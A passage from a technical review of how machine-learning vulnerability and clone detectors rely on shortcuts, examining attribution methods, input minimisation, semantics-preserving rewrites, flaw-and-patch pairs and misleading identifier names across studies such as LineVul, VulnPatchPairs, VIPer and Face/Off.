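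Pintore and colleagues got a much worse result with a stricter measure, detection alignment. LineVul scored only between 0.09 and 0.12 on it, despite an F1 of 0.91 on BigVul. They tried integrated gradients, relevance propagation and two measures based on attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine its tokens. They concluded that the predictions depended mostly on lines without a flaw.

A low alignment doesn't quite prove this, because alignment tends to fall as functions get longer. If the one faulty line in a 50-line function has a score of 1 and every other line has 0.2, the alignment is only 1/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 0.09, even though the faulty line has by far the highest score. Pintore and colleagues don't report the alignment that random scores would give. They also give an alignment of 0 to every vulnerable function that the detector misses, so the average partly reflects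 how many it misses.

LineVul's input limit raises more doubt than either measure. The model takes only the first 512 tokens of a function, and Al Debeyan and colleagues found that 69% of BigVul's vulnerable lines come after that point. Pintore and colleagues report that 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions were too long to fit. LineVul missed only 118 vulnerable functions in all, so it must have correctly flagged at least 308 of the truncated ones. Some of these would have had a faulty line before the cutoff, but LineVul flagged any others without receiving the flaw.

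### What cleaning the data did

Al Debeyan and colleagues used their findings to clean BigVul. They deleted all comments and added the patched versions of vulnerable functions as safe examples. They then removed every vulnerable function that was now identical to its patched version. This reduced the number of vulnerable functions from 10,900 to 7,716, so 29% of the functions labelled vulnerable had differed from their patched versions only in the comments.

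After comments and about 3,200 badly labelled functions were removed from BigVul, LineVul's F1 rose from 92% to 96%, and the share of vulnerable lines with positive scores rose from 62% to 68%. This shows that LineVul can score well on BigVul without comments. But it may not have become better at finding vulnerabilities, because removing the badly labelled functions could raise the score of almost any detector. A fairer comparison would test the models trained before and after these changes on the same cleaned functions.

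The new score is also suspiciously high. Precision on the cleaned data was 98%, so if the test data included the patched functions, LineVul hardly ever flagged one. That would be surprising because many patches change only a line or two, and a function's code alone is rarely enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. The cleaning left other surface cues, such as layout, and LineVul's performance drops sharply when the code is reformatted.

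Using the same analysis, Al Debeyan and colleagues also traced most of the 118 missed functions to CodeBERT's input limit. When they replaced CodeBERT with a model that could read 1,024 tokens, recall on the original data rose from 88% to 93%. On the cleaned data, the longer input did not improve F1.

### Explanations of a whole dataset

An explanation of one function may be an isolated case. In *Explainability-based Debugging of Machine Learning for Vulnerability Discovery*, Sotgiu, Pintor and Biggio (2022) therefore proposed combining explanations across a dataset to find problems in a model's design and training. They applied this method to a CodeBERT detector trained on Devign and found that spurious correlations consistently influenced its decisions. A person still has to inspect the combined results and decide which cues are spurious.

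It can be difficult to decide whether a cue is spurious. *VISION* (2025) describes a graph-based detector that gave weight to `EPERM`, a standard error code meaning "operation not permitted". The paper treats this as a likely spurious correlation, because the error code doesn't determine whether a function fails to check its input. But programs often return `EPERM` after a check fails, so its presence could be weak evidence that the function does check something.

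Counts from the training data can help show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, as long as they cover both classes. Pintore and colleagues discuss a function that uses `strcpy` to copy a name into memory without checking its length. A CodeBERT detector trained on Devign flagged the function, but gave high relevance to a later call to `memcpy`, which wasn't the flaw. Among Devign's vulnerable functions, 766 contain `memcpy` and only 36 contain `strcpy`. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the detector had learned to associate `memcpy` with the label "vulnerable". To support this, they would also need to count the safe functions that contain `memcpy`, because it wouldn't help predict the label if it were equally common in both classes.

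### Cutting a program down

Input minimisation avoids attribution scores altogether. It is the automatic procedure, mentioned earlier, that shortens a program for as long as the detector still flags it. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, adapted the idea from delta debugging, a technique that developers of the Mozilla browser used to shorten files that caused crashes. The procedure has five steps:

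1. Take a vulnerable function that the detector correctly flags.
2. Split its tokens into two parts and try the function without each part.
3. Accept a shorter version only if it compiles, the detector still flags it and the cut has introduced no new flaw.
4. If no cut works, split the code into smaller parts and try again, until the procedure finds nothing more to remove.
5. Check the final version for the original flaw. Suneja and colleagues used Infer, a rule-based code analyser, and fell back on matching the faulty lines where Infer disagreed with the dataset.

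In the earlier example, the original program copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. The shortened version still creates the buffer and the source string, but the loop that did the copying is empty, so the buffer can't overflow.

Suneja and colleagues summarise such results as signal-aware recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags and that still contain the flaw after shortening. If a detector flags 95 of 100 vulnerable functions and 60 of those still contain the flaw after shortening, its recall is 95% and its signal-aware recall is 60%. The table gives their results for a graph-based detector. s-bAbI is a collection of generated programs with buffer overflows, and the GitHub functions come from five real projects.

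| Dataset | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Share of caught flaws that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 99.7% | 62.7% | 63% |
| Juliet | 99.9% | 76.8% | 77% |
| GitHub | 69.8% | 60.8% | 87% |

Detectors with two other designs lost similar amounts. On Juliet and s-bAbI, the flaw remained after shortening in largely the same programs for all three detectors. Suneja and colleagues infer that the detectors had learned the same quirks of the data, but some programs may simply be easier to shorten without losing the flaw.

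The measure can make a detector look better than it is. On average, the procedure removed only 39% to 46% of a program, so a flaw could survive by chance. About 13% of the GitHub functions that the detector caught could not be shortened at all, often because the cut versions wouldn't compile, so their flaws always survived. The result also depends on how the flaw is checked for. When Suneja and colleagues relied on Infer alone in their 2021 follow-up, the share of caught flaws that survived on s-bAbI fell from 63% to about 45%.

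Testing a detector on shortened programs can also be unfair. The programs compile, but they can contain code nobody would write, such as an endless empty loop between two buffers. A detector might use the flaw in complete functions and still misjudge such fragments. If it flags a fragment that doesn't contain the flaw, it has raised a false alarm, but this doesn't prove that it didn't use the flaw in the original program.

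### Are the explanations themselves reliable?

Attribution methods can give different explanations for the same verdict. *Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) applied three of them to the graph-based detector ReVeal, using a known flaw in libxml2, an XML library. A very long string makes a length counter overflow and turn negative, so the program reserves too little memory and a copy writes past the end. One method highlighted code near the crash. Another highlighted the line that stores the length, along with an irrelevant line. The third gave equal weight to the overflowing counter and a harmless `return` statement.

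*Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared ten attribution methods on seven vulnerability detectors, none based on a large language model. It measured fidelity, which is how far the predicted probability of a vulnerability falls when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, and coverage, which is how much of the faulty code those tokens include. High fidelity was not associated with good coverage.

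One experiment used LIME, which fits a simple model to a detector's behaviour around one input, to explain the detector SySeVR on SARD programs. Removing LIME's top seven tokens lowered the detector's predicted probability by 0.86 on average, while removing seven random tokens lowered it by 0.13. Yet LIME's tokens covered only 21% of the code that a fix would change, compared with 15% for random tokens and 86% for the best possible choice of tokens. Marchetto (2024) likewise found that the code features deep-learning detectors use only partly match the causes of the flaws.

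These results could mean that LIME explained SySeVR correctly and that SySeVR relies on irrelevant tokens. Cheng and colleagues are reluctant to draw that conclusion, because small irrelevant edits can also change a detector's prediction. They hid random groups of one to three tokens or graph nodes in each function. Depending on the detector, 43% to 90% of the edits that reversed a prediction left intact both the lines that trigger the flaw and the lines that a fix would change. This makes fidelity hard to interpret, since a method can score well by finding places where small edits change the prediction, even if those places are irrelevant to the flaw. However, most of a function usually lies outside the faulty lines, so most random edits would miss them anyway, and the percentages don't show that the detectors didn't use the flaws.

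There is also a conflict over whether a good explanation should locate the flaw or show what the detector relied on. Ganz and colleagues judge a method by running the program on many generated inputs, steered towards the lines the method highlights, and checking whether it crashes there. This is a sensible test for a programmer who wants to find the flaw, but if a detector relied on a comment, an accurate explanation would highlight the comment and fail. Comparing the highlighted lines with the faulty lines has the same weakness, because a mismatch may come from the detector or the attribution method, and the comparison alone isn't enough to determine which.

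The choice of which line counts as faulty also affects how an explanation should be judged. In many SARD programs, the line where the overflow happens is identical in the flawed and repaired versions, because the repair enlarges a buffer several lines earlier. That line is therefore of little use to a detector trained to tell the versions apart, and an explanation that highlights the buffer's size instead isn't evidence of a shortcut.

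Attribution is more convincing when researchers compare two models and know how their training differed. Cheng and colleagues retrained ReVeal on pairs of flawed and repaired functions that differed mainly in the lines changed by the fix. A working attribution method should point to those lines more often in the retrained model. With Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal values with its gradients, the top seven nodes covered 68% of those lines, up from 40% before retraining. Two other methods that use the network's internal workings improved by less. The two methods that search for influential parts of the graph did not improve, and fidelity fell for all five methods.

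Some of the strongest evidence against these detectors comes from testing them on repaired programs, without using attribution. Cheng and colleagues took flawed SARD programs that the detectors had correctly flagged and repaired them by hand in unfamiliar ways. One program copied 99 characters from a 50-character buffer. The dataset's repair enlarges the buffer to 100 characters, whereas a hand-made repair copies only 50. The detectors recognised only 10% to 32% of the hand-repaired programs as safe, which was 55 to 87 percentage points lower than for the dataset's repairs. They had learned what the usual repairs look like, which was not enough to recognise other safe programs.

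Attribution can still suggest which cue to test. A simple test of LineVul's reliance on comments would be to delete them from the 937 flagged functions and count how many predictions change, without retraining the model. Al Debeyan and colleagues instead retrained the model on comment-free code, so their experiment shows that LineVul can work without comments but not how much the original model relied on them.

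## What can be learned by rewriting code without changing what it does?

Attribution scores can suggest that a classifier relies on a cue. To check, researchers can rewrite the code so that the cue changes but the program's behaviour doesn't, then run the classifier again. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) say that a vulnerability detector should keep its verdict when a rewrite leaves a flaw in place and change it when an edit adds or removes the flaw. A detector that does the first is stable, and one that does the second is responsive.

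A detector's output can stay the same when code is rewritten even if the detector is poor. A detector that flags every function never changes its output, but it is useless. One that only counts local variables also gives the same output when variables are renamed, code is reformatted or comments are added.

A finding that a model is stable applies only to the rewritings tested. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) rewrote conditions, loops and comparisons in four ways, and the performance of the language model UniXcoder fell by only 0.1% on average. But when Risse and Böhme used other rewritings on the Devign dataset, UniXcoder lost more accuracy than the five other models they tested.

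Responding to fixes isn't enough by itself either, because a detector that changed its verdict after every edit would respond to every fix but also to every new comment.

### Learning to ignore one rewriting at a time

Risse and Böhme tested six small transformers, all from 2022 or earlier, including CodeBERT. They wrote 11 code transformations. Some rename the parameters or the function, reorder the parameters, or move the function's body into a separate function. Others add white space, a comment, code that never runs, or an extra function and a call to it. One deletes all comments, one pastes code from the training set into a comment, and the last applies one of the other ten at random to each function.

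Their first algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a model on the original training functions and score it on the original test functions.
2. Rewrite the test functions in one way and score the same model again.
3. Rewrite the training functions in that way too, retrain the model, and score it on the rewritten test functions.
4. Score the retrained model on test functions rewritten in a different way.

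They repeated this for every transformation and every pair of transformations. The table gives the averages for the six models.

| | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 0.657 | 0.872 |
| Change when only the test code is rewritten | −0.025 | −0.043 |
| Change after retraining on the same rewriting | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Change after retraining on a different rewriting | −0.032 | −0.059 |

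In the version of Devign that Risse and Böhme used, 54.4% of functions are labelled "safe", so a detector that flags nothing has an accuracy of 0.544. The models' accuracy was only 0.113 higher, and the 0.025 they lost when the test code was rewritten was about a fifth of that lead.

Some rewritings lowered accuracy far more than others. Adding white space, deleting comments or choosing random new names changed accuracy by about one point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the model, and adding an extra function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1 points.

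Retraining on code rewritten in the same way as the test code restored 69.0% of the lost score on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Retraining on code rewritten in a different way made the drop in score 30.2% larger on Devign and 77.5% larger on VulDeePecker. These percentages are averages over the six models, and the 77.5% is inflated by CoTexT, whose drop grew by more than 200% but only from 0.006 to 0.020. The average drop on VulDeePecker grew by 37%, from 0.043 to 0.059.

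Risse and Böhme conclude that the retrained models had overfitted to the features the rewriting introduced. A model that has seen many irrelevant comments learns to ignore comments, but it doesn't learn to ignore an irrelevant function. Training on a random mixture of the other transformations recovered part of the lost performance, perhaps because several of them are similar.

Retraining on altered functions may have made the models slightly worse at everything, which could explain the extra loss after retraining on a different rewriting. The algorithm compares every score with that of the original model on original code, so a general decline would look like greater sensitivity to rewriting. In an appendix, Risse and Böhme instead compared each retrained model with its own score on original code. Rewriting then did about as much harm as it had done to the original models, which supports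 this explanation. So retraining on a different rewriting gave no protection, but it probably didn't make the models much more sensitive to rewriting.

### Telling a flaw from its fix

The second algorithm tests responsiveness. Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs, a dataset of 26,200 C functions from FFmpeg and QEMU. Half are labeled "vulnerable" in Devign, and the other half are the same functions after the patch. Risse and Böhme trained one version of each of the six models on Devign and another on VulnPatchPairs, and tested every version on both datasets.

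| Training data | Accuracy on Devign | Accuracy on VulnPatchPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

The models trained on Devign could not distinguish flawed code from its fixed version. Their accuracy on pairs of flawed and fixed code ranged from 29.4% to 52.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Training on the pairs helped a little.

The lowest scores are stranger than they look. A model that ignored the patches would give both versions the same verdict, be right about one of them, and score exactly 50%. If C is the share of pairs in which a model judges both versions correctly and R the share in which it gets both wrong, then

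accuracy = (1 + C − R) / 2

CodeBERT's 29.4% means that R was 41 points higher than C, so it passed the flawed version and flagged the repaired one in at least 41% of pairs. Most patches are too small to explain such a consistent reversal. The two halves of the dataset may differ in some other way, since Risse and Böhme extracted the patched functions themselves and took the flawed ones from Devign. CodeBERT's score may reflect its reaction to that difference more than a failure to notice the fix.

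Wrong labels also lower the scores, but not nearly enough to explain them. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the functions labelled "vulnerable" and found that 68 were vulnerable and 23 were not. They could not decide on the other 9. If a function never had a flaw, both versions are safe, so a perfect detector would be marked wrong on one of them. If 23% of pairs were like this, it would still score 88.5%.

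Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, offer a better baseline for paired tests: a detector that flags any function with probability p, whichever version it receives. This detector flags both versions in p² of pairs (64% when p = 0.8), passes both in (1 − p)² (4%), gets both right in p(1 − p) (16%), and gets both wrong equally often. Judging 16% of pairs correctly is therefore not evidence of skill on its own. The paper's net score subtracts the share of pairs with both versions wrong from the share with both right, and it is zero for this detector whatever the value of p.

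They tested 68 language models, seven of them through commercial interfaces. The table shows four of those seven on 1,000 pairs from several sources.

| Model | Both right | Reversed | Both flagged | Both passed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 3.7% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 1.9% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 11.2% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 9.5 |
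| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 1.9% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 9.2 |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 but also reversed far more. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On VulnPatchPairs itself, the seven commercially hosted models judged only 8% to 15% of pairs correctly. Nearly all the models gave both versions the same verdict more often than independent guesses would, so their answers depended largely on the text the two versions share.

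Cichoń and Dmitruk found usable information in the functions themselves, so missing context may not fully explain these low scores, even though a function's own code rarely settles whether it is vulnerable. For six open models, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's internal values as input. The probe ranked the flawed version above the patched one in 81% to 82% of pairs, while the models' written verdicts did so in only 50% to 57%. On pairs of equal length, the probe ranked 78% correctly, compared with 64% for weighted word counts. However, its signal followed the code that patches add, so it may reflect what fixes look like and not whether the flaw was gone.

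A near miss can separate these possibilities. It is an edit that looks like a fix but leaves the flaw open. *Suspected Until Inspected*, a study of access control in web applications, used near misses that check too weak a permission, check the wrong subject or never enforce the result. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) reports results for two coding agents, Claude and Codex, on 31 real fixes:

| | Claude | Codex |
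|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable versions flagged | 29 | 30 |
| Real fixes wrongly flagged | 3 | 7 |
| Near misses flagged | 27 | 30 |
| Real fix passed and near miss flagged | 24 | 23 |

These agents were both responsive and hard to fool with a fake repair. The comparison with VulnPatchPairs shows that the failure on isolated functions isn't a general limit of language models. But the sample is small, and the tasks differ in the type of flaw and the setting, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models.

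Fine-tuning can make a model less responsive to changes in code, depending on what it is trained to tell apart. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained five models with seven or eight billion parameters on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones. Their F1 was between 0.78 and 0.84 on test data of the same kind. When patched versions of the vulnerable functions replaced the unrelated safe ones in the test data, the models flagged 94% to 95% of the patched functions as vulnerable. Their F1 was still about 0.73, roughly what a detector would get by flagging every function.

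Huang and colleagues also rewrote the test functions in seven ways. The models lost 3.9 to 7.2 points of F1, while versions trained to write out their reasoning lost at most 1.1. But when the reasoning versions were trained and tested on pairs, their accuracy was only 52% to 54%, slightly worse than flagging everything. A score that low can't fall much further, so the small drop on the pairs isn't good evidence that these versions had learned to find flaws.

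### Edits that keep a flaw and edits that remove it

Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) tested stability and responsiveness on the same programs in *Are We Learning the Right Features?* Their framework, VIPer, finds a flaw in a program and makes two kinds of edit. Feature-preserving edits change the surrounding code, or even the flaw's size, but keep the flaw, while feature-eliminating edits remove it.

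In one example, a program reserves 10 bytes for ten integers, which need 40, and then copies all ten into that space. VIPer can preserve the overflow by reserving 9 bytes or copying one more byte, or remove it by reserving 40 bytes or copying only 10. Unlike renaming or reformatting, these edits change what the program does, but the correct label after each one is still clear. The edits also look similar to a detector that reads the code as text, because each changes one quantity.

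VIPer covers ten kinds of flaw, mostly errors in handling memory, in programs from SARD. Das and colleagues compared its edits with the dataset's comments in 363 files to check that each edit kept or removed the flaw as intended. They then tested three graph-based detectors (DeepWukong, ReVeal and DeepDFA) and two token-based ones (LineVul and SySeVR).

On average, only about 2% of the feature-preserving edits changed a verdict that should have stayed the same. Someone who ran only this test would have concluded that the detectors were excellent. But about 84% of the feature-eliminating edits left the verdict at "vulnerable".

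In the most extreme case, LineVul's predictions stayed the same after every feature-preserving and feature-eliminating edit, for all the kinds of flaw tested. If a model's prediction does change when a flaw is removed, it is still necessary to check whether it also changes when the flaw remains. When VIPer removed a double free, an error in which a program releases the same memory twice, SySeVR's prediction changed 92% of the time, but it also changed in 36% of the cases where the double free was still there.

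The 84% may exaggerate how badly the detectors would do on programs outside their training data, because VIPer edited programs from the dataset that Das and colleagues used to train them. A detector could recognise an almost unchanged program and repeat the label it had learned. That would also be a shortcut, but a different one from getting the size of a buffer wrong. Still, the result fits Cheng and colleagues' earlier finding that detectors rarely recognised unfamiliar, hand-made repairs in SARD programs.

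### What else can cause a drop?

A drop in a detector's performance after code is rewritten can have several causes, although researchers often treat it as proof of a shortcut. The detector may have relied on an artifact that the rewriting removed or added. The new code may look unlike anything in the training data. Or the rewriting may have removed information that the task legitimately uses, such as the name `password` when the task is to find hard-coded credentials. The table shows how further tests could distinguish these causes in the simplest cases.

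| Cause of the drop | Insert a cue typical of safe code | Retrain without the cue | Compare both models on new projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | More flawed functions pass | Score stays down | Removing the cue costs nothing |
| Unfamiliar-looking code | No special effect | Score recovers | Removing the cue costs nothing |
| Lost evidence | More flawed functions pass | Score stays down | Removing the cue lowers the score |

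Real results can be less clear-cut, because a retrained model can recover by finding another artifact. Still, the table suggests a different reading of Risse and Böhme's first experiment. Most of their transformations only add or move text, so they remove no evidence, and retraining recovered about two thirds of the lost performance. Unfamiliar-looking code would explain these results at least as well as reliance on an artifact in the original data. A detector that changes its verdict because of an irrelevant function has a serious fault, but that doesn't show that its original success depended on a shortcut.

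Risse and Böhme used a language model that predicts each token from the one before it to check whether the rewritten code looked unnatural. Only random parameter names made the code less predictable. This check is weak because it cannot detect that a comment is out of place in the function as a whole, and because code pasted from the training set will be predictable to a model built from that set.

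If a clone detector's result changes after code is rewritten, researchers need to check that the rewriting preserved the code's behaviour before looking for a cause in the detector. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, give the example of turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The usual method moves the step that updates the counter to the end of the loop's body. A `continue` statement in the body will then skip the update, and the loop may never stop.

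Xu and colleagues study clone detectors, which decide whether two pieces of code do the same job. They compiled complete programs before and after rewriting, ran both versions on the same inputs, and found no differences between their results. Such tests are harder to run on code whose flaws depend on other parts of a project. *Beyond True or False* (2026) therefore used simple Juliet programs, marked the lines that cause each flaw, and changed only the other lines. This keeps the labels correct but limits the test to artificial programs.

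Added code can push other code past a model's input limit, where it gets cut off. When Xu and colleagues tested CodeBERT on programs from a coding contest, rewriting pushed 52% of inputs over the estimated limit. Among pairs that CodeBERT had correctly recognised as clones, its classification changed for 15.8% of those newly over the limit, compared with 8.8% of similar pairs that still fitted. Truncation therefore made errors more common but didn't cause all of them.

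Some edits that leave a program's behavior unchanged confuse detectors far more than others. In Xu and colleagues' tests, reordering code altered 90% of the contest programs but lowered CodeBERT's F1 by only 0.1 points, while adding or deleting redundant code lowered it by 74 points. The amount of new code doesn't fully explain such differences. Inserting calculations and inserting branches that never run both made the programs grow by a factor of about 4.35, but the typical detector lost 70 points from the calculations and 48 from the branches.

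Researchers can use dead code, which never affects a program's output, to test whether a model relies on a suspected cue. They insert dead code of the same length at the same place in two copies of a program, with the cue in only one. Any difference between the model's results on the two copies then comes from the cue and not from the extra text.

A random new name removes whatever the old name suggested, while a targeted one suggests the opposite. The three new names in `av_fft_init` were targeted, and they reversed the detector's prediction. Risse and Böhme's random names barely changed accuracy. These results are compatible, because a detector's prediction may change only when a name is strongly misleading. A fair targeted test chooses names by a fixed rule and applies them to the whole test set. Searching for the most damaging names for each function shows how badly the detector can fail,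 but not how often ordinary names mislead it.

If a model relies on an artifact, its errors should lean towards the label that the artifact goes with. Face/Off, by Shen and colleagues, uses this idea to check whether a model's answers move towards the meaning of the borrowed names. An overall score can hide the direction of the errors. When Xu and colleagues tested ASTNN, a clone detector based on syntax trees, on rewritten Java methods, its F1 fell only from 0.96 to 0.89, but it now accepted almost every pair as a clone, including 98.6% of the pairs that weren't. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much newer language model, made the opposite kind of error on the contest programs. It never wrongly matched two programs, but the share of true clones it recognised fell from 97% to 40%.

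Rewriting code sometimes changes only how readily a detector flags it as vulnerable. When *LLMxCPG* (2025) tested a detector on rewritten functions from PrimeVul, precision fell but recall rose. This can happen when a detector flags more functions, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the detector relied on the features that changed.

Das and colleagues' tests of harmless statements show how much these controls can explain. They added either `printf("");`, which prints nothing, or `if(0==1) return;`, which never takes effect, to the start of every function. Graph-based detectors often replace programmers' names with neutral symbols, so renaming may not affect them, but these statements add nodes or edges to the graph. The table shows the change in recall in percentage points.

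| Detector | Empty print statement | Condition that is never true |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | −0.7 | −29.0 |
| ReVeal | −18.4 | −21.4 |
| DeepDFA | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Das and colleagues found an artifact in the SARD dataset that likely explains the losses. In 326 files, the repaired code contains a condition that can never be true, such as `if(5!=5)`. A detector could learn to associate such conditions with the label "safe", and would then miss flaws in any function that contains one. DeepWukong's results are consistent with this, since its recall fell sharply while its precision barely changed.

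The empty print statement is probably not a good control for DeepWukong. DeepWukong's graph records only how statements depend on each other, and the print statement adds no such dependency, so it may barely have changed the detector's input. A better control would be a harmless condition of a kind that doesn't appear in SARD's repairs. DeepDFA was perfectly stable for a similar reason. Its only input is information about how data flow through a function, which neither statement changes.

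The SARD artifact explains little of ReVeal's behavior. The print statement hurt ReVeal's performance almost as much as the condition did, even though it doesn't resemble the repairs. Both statements also affected ReVeal when Das and colleagues used functions from FFmpeg and QEMU instead of SARD. ReVeal may have reacted to any unfamiliar addition.

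## How much do models depend on identifier names?

In renaming tests, models usually perform much better when the new names are random or neutral than when they are misleading.

### Names typical of the opposite label

Rahman and colleagues, who renamed the variables in `av_fft_init`, also tested targeted renaming on whole test sets. They listed the variable names that occur only in vulnerable training functions and those that occur only in safe ones, and sorted each list by frequency. They then replaced the variable names in every vulnerable test function with names from the "safe" list, and those in every safe test function with names from the "vulnerable" list. As a control, they renamed the variables at random.

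A similar experiment inserted a block of five function calls at each of five random places in every test function. The calls were ones that are common in functions with the opposite label. Each block sits behind a condition that is never true, so the calls never run. The control was random dead code. The table shows F1 scores on BigVul for three detectors, all built on language models from 2022 or earlier.

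| Change to the test functions | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Random variable names | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Five commonest names from the opposite list | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Random dead code | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Unexecuted calls typical of the opposite label | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Opposite names and opposite calls | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

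Comparing the two kinds of renaming gives better evidence of a shortcut than either drop alone. Random names remove information and make the code look unfamiliar, but they lowered CodeBERT's F1 by only 0.04. Names from the opposite list also remove the original information, and they lowered F1 by 0.15, even though they are common in the training data and so should look more familiar than random names. The most likely reason for the extra loss is that CodeBERT had learned which names go with which label.

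The evidence for the function calls is a little weaker, because the random dead code may have been shorter than the 25 inserted calls, and longer insertions push more of the original function past the model's input limit. Still, the detectors' scores fell to about 0.09, roughly what a detector would score on BigVul by flagging every function.

Rahman and colleagues report only F1, which doesn't show whether the errors went in the expected direction. Separate counts of missed flaws and false alarms would show this. As a control, they could also have given each function names typical of its own label, which should raise the score if the explanation is right. They chose each test function's new names using its correct label, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary names mislead these detectors.

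On Devign, the same names lowered CodeBERT's F1 from 0.61 to 0.52 and GraphCodeBERT's from 0.62 to 0.58. These scores are hard to interpret because they are all below the F1 of about 0.65 that comes from flagging everything. But the effect on Devign did depend on how common the names were. When Rahman and colleagues drew replacements from the 100 most common names on the opposite list, CodeBERT's score didn't change. With the top 50 it fell to 0.55, and with the top five to 0.52. This would be expected if the detector had learned most about the names that appeared most often in training.

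Names can also help a detector recognise a project, in which case renaming identifiers should do less harm on unfamiliar projects. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* reports that renaming at test time slightly raised the scores of its simple detectors when they were trained on FFmpeg and tested on QEMU. The paper suggests that renaming removed misleading project-specific words. The removal of these words can't be the whole explanation, because the score also rose for a version that used only measurements of the code, not its words. On a random split, renaming lowered this version's score by 0.088, so some of its measurements must have depended on the names, perhaps through their length.

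### One program under four sets of names

Rahman and colleagues studied small models trained for a single task. Shen and colleagues tested general-purpose language models as well in Face/Off, their study of September 2026. They gave models the same code with four sets of names:

- the original names;
- similar names, which they picked using CodeBERT's representation of the code;
- neutral placeholders, such as `func0` and `var1`;
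- misleading names, taken from an unrelated "donor" snippet.

For example, one function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list of numbers. Its name is `mean_absolute_deviation` in the original version, `func0` in the neutral version and `even_odd_count` in the misleading one.

The study used four tasks. In matching, a model decides whether a description fits a piece of code. In summarisation, it describes the code in one sentence, and the score measures the overlap with a reference description. In completion, it finishes a partly written function, which then has to pass tests. In search, it ranks pieces of code by how well they fit a description. The search score is the mean of 1 divided by the rank of the correct piece, so a model that always ranked it second would score 50%. The table shows results for OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 on search and GPT-4o-mini on the other tasks.

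| Task | Original | Similar | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (accuracy, %) | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Summarisation (ROUGE-L) | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completion (passes tests, %) | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
| Search (mean reciprocal rank, %) | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |

The models in the study, including GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, are old for 2026, so the sizes of the drops may not apply to current models.

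The matching accuracy understates the effect of misleading names because half of the descriptions were wrong, and GPT-4o-mini rejected almost all of those whatever the names were. With misleading names, its accuracy was still 67.9%, although it accepted only 39.2% of the correct descriptions. It accepted 59.5% of them with neutral names and 76.5% with the original names.

Completion is an exception to the general pattern, because neutral names did less harm than similar ones. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved slightly with neutral names, from 86.2% to 89.4%. Shen and colleagues suggest that similar names can introduce unwanted associations that a name like `var0` doesn't, but they didn't test this.

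In summarisation, misleading names lowered the scores of the four small fine-tuned models by 45% to 52% and those of the four larger models by 23% to 32%. This difference may be due to fine-tuning rather than size, because the small models had been fine-tuned on code with its original names and so had more opportunity to learn how those names relate to the reference descriptions.

Words alone can account for much of a summary's score. Shen and colleagues put all the tokens of each snippet, including its original names, in random order, so that it was no longer a program, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a summary. The score was 15.0, the same as for intact code with neutral names, compared with 18.8 for the original code. But the score rewards words shared with a reference summary, so a summary can do fairly well by getting the topic right even if it misdescribes what the code does.

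When Shen and colleagues replaced one identifier at a time, changing a function's name lowered the summarisation score more than changing the name of a parameter or local variable. This was true even though the average function name occurred only 1.1 times in a snippet, compared with 3.3 times for a parameter. A likely reason is that function names often summarise what the whole function does.

### Do the answers follow the false names?

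Matching code to a description is easier for anyone when the names are informative, so a lower score with misleading names doesn't prove that the names misled the model. To test whether the names biased answers in a particular direction, Shen and colleagues asked models to choose between the correct description of each snippet and the donor's.

| Model | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
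| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

With neutral names, three of the four models did as well as before, or almost as well, so they could choose correctly using the code itself. The same information was available when the names were misleading, but GPT-4o-mini chose the donor's description 24% of the time.

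The mismatch between names and code might also have confused the models and made them guess. If GPT-4o-mini had guessed in about 47% of cases and answered as usual in the rest, it would also have scored 76%. Adding a third, unrelated description would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, because only a model misled by the names would choose the donor's description more often than the unrelated one.

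The summarisation results provide such a comparison. Summaries of code with misleading names resembled the donor snippet's description more than that of a random third snippet, which guessing alone wouldn't explain. The summaries were still closest to the correct description, so the names had only a partial effect.

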